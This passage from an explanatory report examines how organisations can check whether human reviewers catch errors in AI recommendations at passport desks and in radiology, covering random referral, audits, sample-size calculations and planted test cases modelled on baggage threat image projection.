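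An agency could avoid the first problem by also referring a few travellers at random, including some with strong matches. The EDPS discusses this kind of sampling for systems that handle too many decisions for people to review each one. It recommends samples that represent different groups and more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also notes that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect and misses errors in the cases nobody selects. Random referral at a border avoids the delay but would still miss most errors, since a 1% sample would include only about one in 100 of the impostors the software had wrongly passed.

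### Planning for checkers who fail

An arrangement that works in an experiment can fail if managers reward speed. The EDPS cites a 2025 study of recruitment and lending in which 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness. The EDPS therefore recommends decent working conditions, enough time and protection for staff who override the system.

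Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust" assumes that the people checking may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using the AI system, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well human oversight works. People affected could challenge the oversight in court. These are principles for designing institutions, and their effect on the share of errors caught is not known. Laux acknowledges that they would not guarantee a system free of risk.

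Feedback from travellers and patients can help too. The EDPS suggests feedback forms, clear appeal procedures, anonymous reporting and telling people what changed as a result. This feedback could help staff see which groups the system treats badly, but it will reveal few misses.

### How to find out whether checking works

The EDPS recommends regular external audits. Auditors would check whether staff have enough time and information, whether too many alerts have made them less attentive, and whether the screen should show the machine's answer before or after staff give theirs. They would also check how often staff override the machine, but a low rate could mean either that the machine is accurate or that staff are inattentive. To tell which, auditors need cases where they know the recommendation was wrong.

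The number they need follows from a standard formula. To estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the number of wrong recommendations is

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²

If nobody knows the catch rate beforehand, the safe assumption is 0.5, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 385

If the machine makes one error per 1,000 cases, it would make 385 errors in about 385,000 ordinary cases. Someone would also have to find those errors, including the ones staff missed. An organisation that wants an answer soon has to plant test cases.

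#### Threats that are not in the bag

Airports already test baggage screeners while they work. Screeners decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains, and they rarely see a real bomb. A system called threat image projection therefore adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they found it. This feedback helps keep screeners alert, and the results identify those who miss too many threats. Many countries require airports to use the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

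A border agency could test how well officers check face matches by having a staff member present a similar-looking colleague's passport while the screen shows "match". A hospital could add old mammograms to a radiologist's list, including some in which the software missed a cancer that doctors later confirmed. It would have to keep these test cases separate from real patients' records.

Test cases can mislead if staff recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some projected threats looked unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Frequent tests also increase how often staff encounter errors. An officer who meets a planted impostor every week may search more carefully than one who has never met one, so the measured catch rate may hold only while the tests continue, which is a good reason to keep running them.

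Assessing one officer takes much longer than assessing a group. If one case in 100 were a test, an officer who saw 300 travellers a shift would need about 128 shifts to meet 385 planted impostors. Fifty officers could together meet that many in three shifts, but their results would describe only the group, and the margin of error would exceed 5 percentage points if officers differed greatly.

The organisation can measure how often people overturn correct recommendations by investigating overrides in ordinary cases, which are usually few enough to follow up. Planted errors do not measure this. Even a low rate of wrongful overrides can cancel the benefit of checking. If a machine makes one error per 1,000 cases, an officer who catches 40% of errors improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than about one in 2,500 correct recommendations.

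### Ten seconds or ten minutes

Some arrangements only work if the checker has more time to decide, and others can provide that time. The table compares a passport desk where the officer has 10 seconds with a reading room or second desk where the checker has 10 minutes.

| Arrangement | With 10 seconds | With 10 minutes | Tested under a deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Possible for a face, but uses about half the time | Practical for most cases | Yes, with lay people in a game |
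| Showing evidence | One picture or score at most | Room to check the reasons | Partly, with trauma clinicians |
| Sending on uncertain cases | Gives people longer for the cases they get | Reduces workload | No; researchers combined the answers afterwards |
| Two independent readers | Only in parallel | In parallel or in sequence | No comparison of different time limits |
| Selecting able people | No extra time per case | No extra time per case | Ability tests only, not selection at a working desk |
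| Second desk | Only for referral | Time for an interview or further tests | No published trial found |
| Planted test cases | Already routine in baggage screening | Possible | Used in practice, but not as a test of AI advice |

At a passport desk with 10 seconds per traveller, selecting able officers and letting the machine handle the easiest cases look more promising than giving officers longer explanations. Officers would still need an easy way to refer a traveller, and the machine would have to send them some strong matches at random. A radiologist with 10 minutes has time to record a first opinion, examine the AI's evidence and ask a colleague who has seen neither the radiologist's opinion nor the AI's.

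An agency could test these combinations by randomly assigning different arrangements to different days and planting the same kinds of impostor under each. It would need about 385 planted cases under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%.
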